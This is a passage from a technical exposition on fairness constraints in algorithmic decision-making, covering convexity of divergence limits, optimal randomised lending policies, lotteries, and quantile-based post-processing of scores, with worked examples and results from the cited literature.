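This can trap a search for the best model. Suppose the groups are equally large and their repayment rates are as follows:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Group | Repayment rate |
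|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Without a fairness constraint, the best linear model has weights of 0.2 on *x*₁ and 0.6 on *x*₂, and its mean squared error is 0.15. The best fair model uses only *x*₂ and has an error of 0.16. The best model that uses only *x*₁ has an error of 0.24, but a local search that starts there stays there, because any small weight on *x*₂ breaks the constraint and any small change to *w*₁ or *c* raises the error.

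If the constraint allows a Wasserstein-1 distance of up to 0.05, the smaller weight can be as large as 0.05, but a search can still get stuck at a worse model than the constraint allows. A search starting from *x*₁ stops at an error of 0.226, while the best model within the tolerance has an error of 0.156.

Replacing the hard limit with a penalty doesn't restore convexity either. Rychener and colleagues describe penalised training as "generically non-convex" even for linear models with a convex prediction loss. With squared MMD, they point out, the penalty is a sum of convex and concave functions of the parameters. The squared 𝓛²-distance shows where these come from. Twice its value is

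$$2\,\mathbb{E}|Z-W| - \mathbb{E}|Z-Z'| - \mathbb{E}|W-W'| ,$$

where *Z* and *Z*′ are scores of two random members of one group, and *W* and *W*′ of the other. In a linear model, the difference between two people's scores is linear in the weights, so its absolute value is convex. The first term is therefore convex, and the two subtracted terms are concave. If the weights in the example move in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the whole expression rises from 0 to 0.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. A convex function that is zero at both ends could not rise above zero in between.

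Rychener and colleagues consider the loss of convexity a minor concern for neural networks, whose training problems are non-convex even without a fairness penalty. It matters more for linear and logistic regression, where standard methods would otherwise reliably find the optimal value.

The table covers total variation, KL divergence, squared MMD and IPMs in general. An entry marked "no" means that convexity can fail, although particular cases, such as a limit on the difference in average scores, may still be convex.

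| What varies | Convex? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Population, with a fixed scoring rule | Yes | Each group's score distribution is linear in its feature distribution |
| Joint distribution, with fixed group shares | Yes | Dividing by a constant share preserves linearity |
| Joint distribution, with varying group shares | No | The shares are denominators, so two fair populations can have an unfair mixture |
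| Randomised policy, with a fixed population | Yes | The probability of each score is linear in the policy's probabilities |
| Scoring function, with a fixed population | No | Averaging two rules can create scores that neither rule assigns |
| Model parameters, with a fixed population | No, even for linear models | Averaging the weights of linear models averages their scores |

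## Finding the best randomised policy

For a fixed population, a limit on any of these divergences is a convex constraint on the randomised policy, and expected utility is linear in the policy. A standard solver can therefore find the best policy. The dual problem shows how that policy treats each applicant and how the treatment depends on the choice of divergence.

### The program

The variables are the probabilities π(*z* | *x*, *g*) that someone with features *x* in group *g* gets decision *z*. The designer knows the group shares *s*₀ and *s*₁, the distribution of features in each group, and the utility *u*(*x*, *g*, *z*) of each decision. The problem is

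$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_g s_g \sum_x \Pr(x\mid g) \sum_z \pi(z\mid x,g)\,u(x,g,z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(P_1,P_0)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the groups' distributions of decisions, and the probabilities for each person are non-negative and sum to 1. With 1,000 combinations of features, two groups and three possible decisions, there are 6,000 variables.

Each measure needs its own extra variables and constraints:

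| Measure | What to add | Type of program |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | For each decision, *t*(*z*) ≥ *P*₁(*z*) − *P*₀(*z*) and *t*(*z*) ≥ 0; the *t*(*z*) sum to at most ε | Linear |
| KL divergence | For each decision, *t*(*z*) ≥ *P*₁(*z*) ln(*P*₁(*z*)/*P*₀(*z*)); the *t*(*z*) sum to at most ε | Exponential cone |
| MMD | The vector *L*ᵀ(*P*₁ − *P*₀) has length at most ε, where *K* = *LL*ᵀ is the kernel matrix | Second-order cone |
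| Wasserstein-1 | At each grid point, −*t*ₖ ≤ *F*₁(*z*ₖ) − *F*₀(*z*ₖ) ≤ *t*ₖ; the sum of (*z*ₖ₊₁ − *z*ₖ)*t*ₖ is at most ε | Linear |

For total variation, the smallest possible *t*(*z*) is the amount by which *P*₁(*z*) exceeds *P*₀(*z*), or zero if it doesn't, and these excesses add up to the total variation. In the Wasserstein-1 row, *F*₀ and *F*₁ are the cumulative distributions, and the sum is the area between them. The two cone programs are standard convex problems with reliable solvers. But Khodadadian and colleagues warn that a general convex program can become too large to solve when there are many feature values, which is one reason they recommend total variation.

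### Prices on decisions

An IPM limit amounts to many linear limits, one for each test function ψ. The average of ψ in group 1 may exceed its average in group 0 by at most ε. (All the generators here treat the groups symmetrically, so it doesn't matter which comes first.) To derive the dual, put a price λ on each unit of disparity and let ψ be the worst-case test function. The designer then maximises

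$$\mathbb{E}[u] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\psi] - \varepsilon\big).$$

All three averages are sums over people, so the problem splits into a separate one for each person. People with features *x* in group 1 make up a fraction *s*₁Pr(*x* | 1) of the population, which is their weight in the utility term, but a fraction Pr(*x* | 1) of their own group, which is their weight in the disparity term. Dividing by the first weight shows that the best policy gives each person the decision that maximises

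$$u(x,1,z) - \frac{\lambda\,\psi(z)}{s_1}\ \text{ in group 1,}\qquad u(x,0,z) + \frac{\lambda\,\psi(z)}{s_0}\ \text{ in group 0.}$$

It randomises only when two or more decisions tie for the maximum. The dual problem chooses the price and the test function:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \psi\in\Psi}\ \lambda\varepsilon + s_1\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_z\Big\{u(X,1,z)-\tfrac{\lambda\psi(z)}{s_1}\Big\}\,\Big|\,1\Big] + s_0\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_z\Big\{u(X,0,z)+\tfrac{\lambda\psi(z)}{s_0}\Big\}\,\Big|\,0\Big].$$

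Any λ and ψ give an upper bound on the utility of every policy that meets the fairness constraint. If the generator is convex, the lowest of these bounds equals the best utility such a policy can achieve. If it isn't convex, as with the Kolmogorov distance, the designer can add all mixtures of its test functions, and the limits of those mixtures, without changing the metric.

So the choice of measure determines the shape of the adjustment. For total variation, ψ is 1 for decisions more common in group 1 and 0 for those more common in group 0. The adjustments to two decisions never differ by more than λ/*s*₁ in group 1 or λ/*s*₀ in group 0, even if one decision is a refusal and the other a very large loan. For Wasserstein-1, ψ changes by at most one unit per unit of *z*, so similar decisions get similar adjustments, but the adjustments to very different decisions can be far apart. For MMD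 with a Gaussian kernel, ψ is a smooth curve equal to the kernel matrix times *P*₁ − *P*₀, divided by the MMD.

KL divergence has no single test function for both groups, but the same method works with derivatives. Write *r*(*z*) = *P*₁(*z*)/*P*₀(*z*). The derivative of KL(*P*₁‖*P*₀) with respect to *P*₁(*z*) is ln *r*(*z*) + 1, and with respect to *P*₀(*z*) it is −*r*(*z*). The constant 1 affects all decisions equally, so it drops out, and the best policy maximises

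$$u(x,1,z) - \frac{\lambda}{s_1}\ln r(z)\ \text{ in group 1,}\qquad u(x,0,z) + \frac{\lambda}{s_0}\,r(z)\ \text{ in group 0.}$$

For a general f-divergence, *f*′(*r*) replaces ln *r*, and *r f*′(*r*) − *f*(*r*) replaces *r*.

Unlike the adjustment for total variation, the KL adjustment has no upper bound. If group 1 almost never gets some decision that group 0 does get, ln *r* is a large negative number and the bonus for giving that decision to group 1 is very large. A limit on KL(*P*₁‖*P*₀) allows policies that never give group 1 the best decisions, but the best policy never does this if the limit is binding and utilities are finite.

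### A lending example

Suppose two equally large groups have repayment probabilities *p* that range uniformly from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1. A loan is worth *p* − 0.5 to the lender and a refusal is worth nothing. Without a constraint, the lender approves everyone with *p* above 0.5, which is 50% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1.

We now limit total variation to 0.05. Refusals are more common in group 1, so ψ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. The dual rule penalises a refusal by an extra 2λ in group 1 and rewards it by an extra 2λ in group 0, so the thresholds become 0.5 − 2λ for group 1 and 0.5 + 2λ for group 0. Raising group 0's threshold by 2λ reduces the fraction of that group who get loans by 2λ. Lowering group 1's threshold by 2λ increases its fraction by 2λ/0.8, because that group's probabilities cover a shorter range. The gap between the two fractions is therefore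 0.125 − 4.5λ, which equals 0.05 when λ = 1/60.

| Limit on total variation | Thresholds, groups 0 and 1 | Selection rates, groups 0 and 1 | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.500 and 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.533 and 0.467 | 0.467 and 0.417 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.556 and 0.444 | 0.444 and 0.444 | 1.9% |

With a limit of 0.05, the policy earns 0.0900 per applicant, down from 0.0906. Putting λ = 1/60 into the dual formula also gives 0.0900, which proves that no policy within the limit can do better.

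The loss is proportional to the square of the reduction in the gap, because the first applicants affected are those on whom the lender roughly breaks even. Removing 60% of the gap causes only 36% of the loss that removing all of it would.

Group size matters because the dual rule divides by the group share. If group 1 made up a tenth of applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as group 0's. The thresholds would be 0.445 for group 1 and 0.506 for group 0. The lower threshold would help group 1's members get loans, but if group 1 had the higher selection rate, the rule would raise its threshold nine times as far as it lowered group 0's.

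Published results for yes-or-no classification have the same form. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives thresholds of one half plus or minus *t*/(2 × group share). The extra 2 appears because the utility there is accuracy, and predicting "yes" changes expected accuracy by 2*p* − 1, twice the value of the loan in the example. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that the smaller group gets the larger shift because a shift that affects fewer people reduces overall accuracy less. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that disparity never rises as the multiplier *t* increases, so a designer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026)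 instead fixes λ, which then determines the tolerance.

### If the policy can't use group

The law may forbid the lender to use group membership. The variables are then π(*z* | *x*). If *q*(*x*) is the probability that someone with features *x* belongs to group 1, the best policy maximises

$$u(x,z) - \lambda\,\psi(z)\left(\frac{q(x)}{s_1} - \frac{1-q(x)}{s_0}\right),$$

where *u*(*x*, *z*) is the average utility for people with those features. The adjustment now depends on how strongly a person's features indicate their group.

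In the lending example, a lender who sees only *p* can end up rejecting some of the most reliable borrowers because their high *p* reveals their group. Everyone above 0.8 belongs to group 0, so rejecting them reduces the gap quickly. Below 0.8 the groups are mixed, and changing decisions there has little effect on the gap. With a limit of 0.05, the best policy approves applicants between 0.459 and 0.8, rejects those between 0.8 and 0.865, and approves those above 0.865. Utility falls by 13%, compared with 0.7% when the lender can use group. A lender could require that approval never become less likely as *p* rises, which adds only linear constraints but reduces utility further.

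### Why the program needs lotteries

The best policy needs to randomise when there are only a few scores, but not in the lending example, where *p* is continuous and ties therefore have probability zero.

The three-score lender described earlier, who earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, approves only applicants who score 0.8, which is 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. If the groups are equally large and the limit on total variation is 0.05, the lender loses the least utility by approving each top scorer in group 0 with probability 0.7. This lowers the group's approval rate to 35% and utility from 0.16 to 0.13 per applicant. Without randomising, the lender has to approve either all or none of the people with a given score in a given group, and the best such policy within the limit is to reject everybody.

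*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy exact parity are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. Both have an error rate of 1/2, while a randomised rule reduces it to 3/8.

For yes-or-no decisions, some optimal policy randomises for at most one combination of features and group. This follows from a standard fact about linear programs, because the fairness limit adds at most one binding linear constraint.

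Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, randomise between thresholds to make a trained classifier satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true-positive and false-positive rates. Randomising between thresholds makes the pairs in between achievable, so the achievable pairs form a convex region. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds are linear in these rates, so finding the best policy under them is a linear program. Predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group, involves a ratio. Fixing a target value for the ratio makes the constraint linear, so they repeat the calculation over a grid of targets.

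On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether US defendants reoffend, the method was set to limit the gaps in selection rates, true-positive rates, false-positive rates and predictive parity to 0.05. The gap in selection rates fell from 0.28 to 0.05, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. An ideal repair that had access to the test data reached 62%. On ACSIncome, a US census dataset, with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. After the group thresholds were chosen, random flips changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. A rival method that limited only the gap in selection rates reduced it to 0.06 on both datasets and lost one point of accuracy, so most of the first method's accuracy loss came from adding the other criteria.

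### Three loan sizes

With only two decisions, every IPM is a multiple of the gap in selection rates, so all IPMs give the same best policy once the tolerance is rescaled. KL differs slightly because its adjustments for the two groups have different formulas. But in the two-group lending example, a KL limit of 0.0051 gives the same thresholds as a total variation limit of 0.05, to three decimal places.

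With a third decision, the measures disagree. Suppose the lender can offer no loan, a small loan of 1 unit or a large loan of 2 units, worth 0, *p* − 0.4 and 2*p* − 1. Without a constraint, applicants need a *p* of at least 0.4 for a small loan and 0.6 for a large one. With the same two groups as before, the decisions are:

| | No loan | Small loan | Large loan | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
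| Group 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The next table compares the best policies under four limits, each set so that the gap in average loan size falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 unit, and the KL divergence averages over group 1.

| Limit | Group 0 thresholds, small and large | Group 1 thresholds, small and large | Utility lost |
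|---|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ 0.10 | 0.400 and 0.622 | 0.400 and 0.578 | 0.14% |
| KL ≤ 0.028 | 0.405 and 0.616 | 0.396 and 0.582 | 0.10% |
| MMD ≤ 0.134 | 0.409 and 0.613 | 0.391 and 0.587 | 0.07% |
| Wasserstein-1 ≤ 0.20 | 0.411 and 0.611 | 0.389 and 0.589 | 0.07% |

Total variation moves only the threshold for large loans. Refusals and small loans are both more common in group 1, so ψ is 1 for both, and the lender gains nothing by turning a refusal into a small loan. After the adjustment, 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 still get a loan of some size. The Wasserstein-1 test function falls by one unit at each step in loan size, so both thresholds move equally, and the gap between the shares of each group that get a loan shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5. The MMD policy is close to the Wasserstein-1 policy, and the KL policy is about halfway between the Wasserstein-1 and total variation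 policies.

The best policy under the Wasserstein-1 limit performs best here, but that follows from how the example sets the tolerances. All four policies satisfy this limit, so the best policy under it must do at least as well as the others. If the main worry is a gap in who gets any loan at all, the designer should limit that gap directly, since the total variation policy doesn't reduce it.

### Repairing the data or the decisions

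Several papers solve programs of this kind for data with finitely many feature values. Khodadadian and colleagues study the trade-off curve for their convex repairs to an existing classifier. The curve gives the lowest disparity attainable at each level of error. It is convex, and for total variation it consists of straight segments. The three-score example has only one segment, so each 0.01 reduction in the tolerance, from 0.20 down to exact parity, lowers utility by 0.002.

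A repair can randomly change people's features before classification or their decisions afterwards. For yes-or-no decisions, changing the features can reproduce the effect of every random change to the decisions if and only if the classifier always gives yes for some feature values and always gives no for others. The pre-processor can then replace an applicant's features with a value of either kind, using whatever probability it needs.

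Farokhi (2021), in *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, repairs data without assuming a particular classifier. The repair randomly alters features to bring the total variation between the groups' data within a set tolerance, while changing the data as little as possible, also measured by total variation. The same bound holds for the outputs of any model that uses only the repaired data. Finding the best repair is a linear program with 2*n*² main variables, where *n* is the number of feature values.

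For exact parity, Farokhi relates the repair to the total variation barycenter. This is the distribution *Q* that minimises

$$s_0\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,Q_0) + s_1\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,Q_1),$$

where *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ are the groups' original feature distributions. Finding it is also a linear program. Farokhi presents it as the best compromise between the groups, but with two groups of different sizes it isn't a compromise at all. By the triangle inequality, the sum is at least the smaller share times TV(*Q*₀, *Q*₁), and only the larger group's distribution attains this. The cheapest repair leaves the majority alone and changes the minority's data to match. If the groups are equally large, *Q*₀, *Q*₁ and every mixture of them are equally good.

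The minimum is also a lower bound on how much an exact repair must change the data. No change is necessary once the tolerance reaches the original distance between the groups, so the bound can't hold for every tolerance, although Farokhi says it does.

Farokhi applied the method to about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census, using weekly working hours and years of education as features and gender as the sensitive attribute. With a tolerance of 0.1, men's and women's data became very similar at long working hours, but women still made up most of those working short hours.

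### Limits on information

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* replaces utility with the mutual information between the output and the task, which is the quantity the designer wants to predict. It also caps how much information the output may carry about the data. If the output may reveal at most ε about group and carry at most *r* about the data, its information about the task is at most

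$$\min\{H(T\mid S)+\varepsilon,\ H(T\mid X)+r\}.$$

Here *T* is the task, *S* the group and *X* the data, and *H*(*T* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the task once the group is known. The first bound holds because an output can carry only the information about the task that the group doesn't already reveal, plus at most ε through what the output reveals about the group. The paper constructs randomised outputs that attain this bound when the task determines the group and *r* is large enough. These constructions can use the group and the true answer to the task, which a real predictor doesn't have, so they show what is possible in principle.

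When the output can depend only on the data, exact parity can make the output useless. Suppose a lender sees only whether a credit report is good, and 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have good reports. If the lender approves good reports with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, the approval rates differ by 0.2 × |*a* − *b*|. Exact parity forces *a* and *b* to be equal, so the lender must ignore the report. With a tolerance of 0.05, *a* and *b* can differ by up to 0.25. The paper proves that exact parity forces the output to be independent of the data whenever there are as many feature values as groups and the matrix of group probabilities given the data is invertible.

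Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, require every single output to reveal little about group, because an average can hide a rare output that reveals a lot. They measure this with a chi-squared distance, a sum of squared relative differences. For a small tolerance ε, the problem becomes approximately quadratic, and with two groups its solution comes directly from the singular vectors of a matrix. In their numerical example, this approximation gives about 5.1ε² nats of information about the task. It fails by ε = 0.05, the largest value they plot, where it gives 0.0128 nats even though the data contain only 0.0095.

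### One decision for everyone

All these programs can give different people different decisions, or different odds of a decision. Many public decisions don't allow this. For example, a city chooses one transport budget for all its residents.

Suppose a city divides its budget between buses and trains, with a share *x* going to buses. Each group has two members. In group 0, one person gets a benefit of 1 from either service and the other gets none. In group 1, one person benefits only from buses and the other only from trains, so their benefits are *x* and 1 − *x*. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' benefits is the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*. It is zero if the whole budget goes to one service and 0.5 if the city splits it evenly. So the constraint isn't convex in *x*, even though each person's benefit is linear in *x*.

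Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, study problems of this kind, looking for the decision that minimises the largest Wasserstein distance between groups' utilities while keeping total cost close to its minimum. They prove that this is strongly NP-hard, even when the possible decisions form a region with flat sides and utilities are linear, so an efficient algorithm for every case is unlikely to exist. The problem is hard because the distance compares people at the same rank in each group, and their ranks change with the decision.

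Their exact method records the ranks with yes-or-no variables, whose number grows with the square of the number of people. For larger problems they alternate between ranking people under the current decision and finding the best decision with that ranking held fixed. This often finds the optimum but is not guaranteed to. They judge the result against a lower bound. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap in average utilities, and for linear utilities that gap is convex in the decision, so minimising it gives the bound. In the transport example both groups always have an average benefit of 0.5, so the bound is zero and does not measure how unfair an even split would be.

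The same problem arises when decisions must be whole numbers, because combining half of one plan with half of another may not give a possible plan. The city could pick between plans by tossing a coin, which makes expected utility linear again, but residents would still live with whichever plan was picked.

### The objection to lotteries

A lottery gives different decisions to people with identical features. Under the three-score lender's best policy, a randomly chosen 70% of group 0's top scorers get a loan and the rest don't.

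*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists objections to equalising groups' error rates by randomising a finished classifier's decisions. The method picks the people who get random decisions by chance, so those people aren't necessarily the ones the classifier is least sure about. If it randomises decisions for the group with fewer errors, that group does worse while the other gains nothing.

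The first objection is weaker against the best policy, which randomises only where two decisions tie after the adjustment. Jiang and Dobriban use random flips that can affect anyone, and they leave confining the flips to part of the population for future work. The second objection still applies, because the three-score lender meets the limit entirely by refusing loans to group 0.

A lottery also gives rejected applicants a reason to reapply. If top scorers in group 0 can reapply once after a rejection, their chance of approval rises from 70% to 91%. The group's approval rate becomes 45.5%, and the gap becomes 15.5 points, three times the limit. The lender can prevent this by making one draw per person and keeping the result on file. It could also replace the lottery with a fixed rule that imitates it, but *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that an earlier procedure for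 this typically gave similar people very different predictions.

Dwork and colleagues use lotteries for the opposite purpose, to treat similar people alike. A threshold can approve one applicant and reject another who is almost identical, but a lottery can raise the probability of approval gradually. Their method requires that two people's approval probabilities differ by no more than the distance set for that pair. They use linear programming duality to find the largest gap in approval rates that such a policy can create between two groups. If no distance is greater than 1, this gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance applied to people instead of scores.

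In the two-group lending example, if the distance between two applicants is the difference in their repayment probabilities, the earthmover distance is 0.1. Approving each applicant with probability *p* gives approval rates of 50% and 40%, which reaches this maximum. But it loses 47% of the lender's utility, because it approves many poor risks and rejects many good ones.

The best policy under the total variation limit uses no lottery, but it treats similar people differently. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.5 gets a loan in group 1 and is refused one in group 0. Dwork and her co-authors accept some differences of this kind when they require parity, but they keep them small. Their method first matches each minority member to a lottery over majority members, keeping the distance between matched people as small as possible and giving similar people similar lotteries. It then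 finds the best policy for the majority, counting the losses of the minority members matched to them, and gives each minority member the decision of a majority member drawn from their lottery. The result satisfies parity within the tolerance and treats similar people within each group similarly. Between the groups, the largest violation of similar treatment for each minority member, averaged over the minority, is at most the average distance between matched people.

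## Adjusting a continuous score after training

An organisation that has trained a model to produce a continuous score, such as a predicted income or a probability of repayment, may not want to retrain it. Post-processing keeps the model and changes only its output. The usual method finds each person's rank within their own group and returns an adjusted score for that rank. Members of the same group therefore stay in the same order, but people in different groups with the same original score can receive different adjusted scores.

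### Convexity in the quantile functions

A group's quantile function *Q*(*u*) gives the score at rank *u*, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. On a line, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is to match people of equal rank. The Wasserstein distance of order *p* is therefore a norm of the gap between the two quantile functions:

$$W_p = \Big(\int_0^1 |Q_0(u)-Q_1(u)|^p\,du\Big)^{1/p} .$$

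With *p* = 1, this distance is the average gap, the Wasserstein-1 distance used so far. With *p* = 2, it is the root-mean-square gap. As *p* grows, it approaches the largest gap at any rank, written *W*∞. Norms are convex, so if two pairs of quantile functions each satisfy the same limit on one of these distances, their average does too.

Averaging quantile functions, like averaging people's scores, is different from mixing populations or policies, and a divergence can be convex under one operation but not the other. For example, suppose half of group 0 scores 0 and half scores 1. The total variation between the groups is 0.5 if all of group 1 scores 0, and also if all of group 1 scores 1. Averaging those two quantile functions puts all of group 1 at 0.5, and total variation rises to 1. A limit on the Kolmogorov distance is still convex in the quantile functions, because it only requires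 each group's score at rank *u* to be at least the other group's score at rank *u* − ε.

Of the three Wasserstein distances, only Wasserstein-1 (*W*₁) is an IPM. Every IPM is convex under mixing, but *W*₂ and *W*∞ are not. Suppose everyone scores 0 at one branch of a bank, while at another branch everyone in group 0 scores 1 and everyone in group 1 scores 0. All three distances are 0 at the first branch and 1 at the second, so each averages 0.5. If each group has equally many members at both branches, pooling them gives a *W*₁ of 0.5, but a *W*₂ of 0.71 and a *W*∞ of 1, which exceed that average. *W*₂ and *W*∞ therefore can't be interpreted as a gap in expected utility the way an IPM can. But because *W*₁ ≤ *W*₂ ≤ *W*∞, any upper limit on *W*₂ or *W*∞ also applies to *W*₁.

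### Keeping the average and closing the gap

Wang and colleagues find the best adjusted scores for each distance when that distance is limited. With squared loss, if the original score is each person's true expected outcome, changing it raises the expected loss by the square of the change. For any target distribution, keeping people in rank order minimizes the average increase. So the problem reduces to choosing two adjusted quantile functions, *Q̃*₀ and *Q̃*₁, close to the original ones.

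Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the group shares. At each rank, write *M* = *s*₀*Q*₀ + *s*₁*Q*₁ for the average score across groups and Δ = *Q*₀ − *Q*₁ for the gap, with tildes for the adjusted versions. Expanding the squares splits the added loss into two parts:

$$s_0\|Q_0-\tilde Q_0\|^2 + s_1\|Q_1-\tilde Q_1\|^2 = \|M-\tilde M\|^2 + s_0 s_1\|\Delta-\tilde\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where ‖·‖² is the average square over ranks. The fairness limit applies only to the gap, so changing the average would add loss for nothing. The best solution keeps *M* as it is, moves Δ the least distance that satisfies the limit, and sets

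$$\tilde Q_0 = M + s_1\tilde\Delta ,\qquad \tilde Q_1 = M - s_0\tilde\Delta .$$

Each distance gives a rule for the new gap. Under *W*₁, the rule subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets any gap smaller than that amount to zero (soft-thresholding). Under *W*₂, it multiplies every gap by the same factor. Under *W*∞, it reduces every gap larger than ε to ε and leaves the rest unchanged (clipping). Wang and colleagues prove that the adjusted scores still rise with rank under all three rules.

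For example, suppose two groups are equally large and each divides into equal thirds. Group 0 scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85, and group 1 scores 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The gaps are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.05, the three rules leave these gaps:

| Limit | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *W*₁ ≤ 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.0029 |
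| *W*₂ ≤ 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.0045 |
| *W*∞ ≤ 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0054 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0085 |

Under the *W*₁ limit, the lowest-scoring third of group 1 has all of the remaining gap, and everyone else has exact parity. Under *W*₂, each third keeps 27% of its original gap, so the lowest third is still the furthest behind. Under *W*∞, all three thirds are 0.05 behind, and the top third gains nothing because its gap was already within the limit.

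The *W*₁ and *W*∞ solutions both leave an average gap of 0.05 and differ only in how they distribute it among applicants. Soft-thresholding adds less squared loss because closing a large gap completely adds a lot. A designer who cares most about the people furthest behind should therefore be wary of a *W*₁ limit, although it is the only one of the three that is an IPM. A limit on *W*∞, like one on *W*₁, does not ensure similar approval rates at a single cutoff. After clipping, the lowest third of group 0 scores 0.375 and that of group 1 scores 0.325, so a cutoff of 0.35 would approve everyone in group 0 but only two thirds of group 1.

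Because the overall average stays fixed, raising one group's average score lowers the other's. These changes are inversely proportional to group size, so a smaller group's average moves further, as it did under the best randomised policy. In the example, the *W*₁ rule raises the lowest third of group 1 from 0.20 to 0.275 and lowers the lowest third of group 0 from 0.50 to 0.425.

### Results on simulated and census data

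In practice the designer has to estimate the quantile functions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary predictor without a fairness constraint.
2. Use a separate calibration sample to estimate the distribution of its scores in each group.
3. Adjust the estimated quantile functions to meet the tolerance.
4. For each new person, find the rank of the score within the group and return the adjusted score at that rank.

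With more than two groups or another convex loss, step 3 generally has no closed-form solution, but the problem is still convex. Wang and colleagues solve it on a grid of ranks by gradient descent, returning to the permitted set after each step. Under their assumptions, the squared error of the estimated quantile functions is at most on the order of the predictor's squared error plus 1/*n*, where *n* is the calibration sample size.

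The first test of the method used simulated data, with 2,000 people in two equal groups and 50 repetitions. Setting the *W*₂ tolerance at half the original gap removed almost half of the gap on new data and added about a quarter as much error as exact parity did. This matches the decomposition, in which halving every gap adds a quarter of the loss that removing the gaps adds. In a second simulation, where the groups had an extra difference only among high scorers, clipping left about 62% of ranks unchanged in a typical run.

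A group's size affects how far its scores move. In a simulation with three groups making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, halving the original gap moved the smallest group's scores by 1.58 (root mean square) and the largest group's by 0.54.

The census study used 207,019 California adults from the 2018 American Community Survey. A gradient-boosting model predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including education, occupation and working hours. Race was used only to define the groups. The average gap between predictions for White and non-White adults was 0.187, or about 20% in income. Adjusting for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap on new data, and the share of variance explained (*R*²) fell by only 0.0078 from 0.582.

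A tolerance of about half the original gap recovered 61% of that loss under both *W*₁ and *W*₂, whereas the decomposition predicts 73% for *W*₂. Part of the shortfall comes from estimating ranks, which reduces accuracy even when the adjustment is tiny. *R*² jumped by 0.0008 at the end of the range, where the software stopped using estimated ranks and returned the original predictions. Excluding that jump, the method recovered about 69%.

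Among White, Black and Asian adults, the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance. An analyst who compared each group only with White adults would have missed it. Adjusting for exact parity reduced this gap from 0.279 to 0.082 on new data. The gap didn't reach zero because the adjustment matches the groups in the calibration sample, and new people's ranks are only estimates. The tolerance therefore applies to the fitted curves, and the designer has to check the actual predictions separately.

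### Exact parity

At ε = 0 the gap disappears, and everyone gets the average of the two groups' scores at their rank. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derived this solution for squared loss. The barycenter is the distribution the groups then share, which minimises the weighted average of the squared *W*₂ distances to their original distributions. With two groups, exact parity adds *s*₀*s*₁*W*₂² to the mean squared error. In the salary example from Rychener and colleagues, *W*₂² is 1/12, so the formula gives the increase of 0.021 found there.

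Ranking also handles ties poorly. All the older candidates in that example have the same prediction, so they have no natural order. A common remedy is to add a little random noise to the scores, but that noise, however small, would determine which older candidates get 0.25 and which get 0.75. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that no single score has positive probability, but many models, including decision trees, give the same score to many people.

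*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the solution to other losses. It assumes that the expected loss is lower when people with higher expected outcomes get higher predictions, which holds for many common losses. The best fair predictor then uses the same quantile function for all groups. At each rank, the function's value is the prediction that minimises the average expected loss across groups, weighted by group size.

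For squared loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, this value is again the weighted average of the groups' scores. For absolute loss it is the median of the groups' combined outcomes at that rank, which has no general formula. The choice of loss can change how much each group's scores move. Suppose that at some rank group 0 has a score of 0.6 and group 1 has 0.4, and that group 0 makes up 60% of the population. Squared loss gives everyone at that rank 0.52. If outcomes vary little around the scores, absolute loss gives everyone close to 0.6, because most outcomes are near that value, so nearly all the change is in group 1's scores.

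### Parity over part of the distribution

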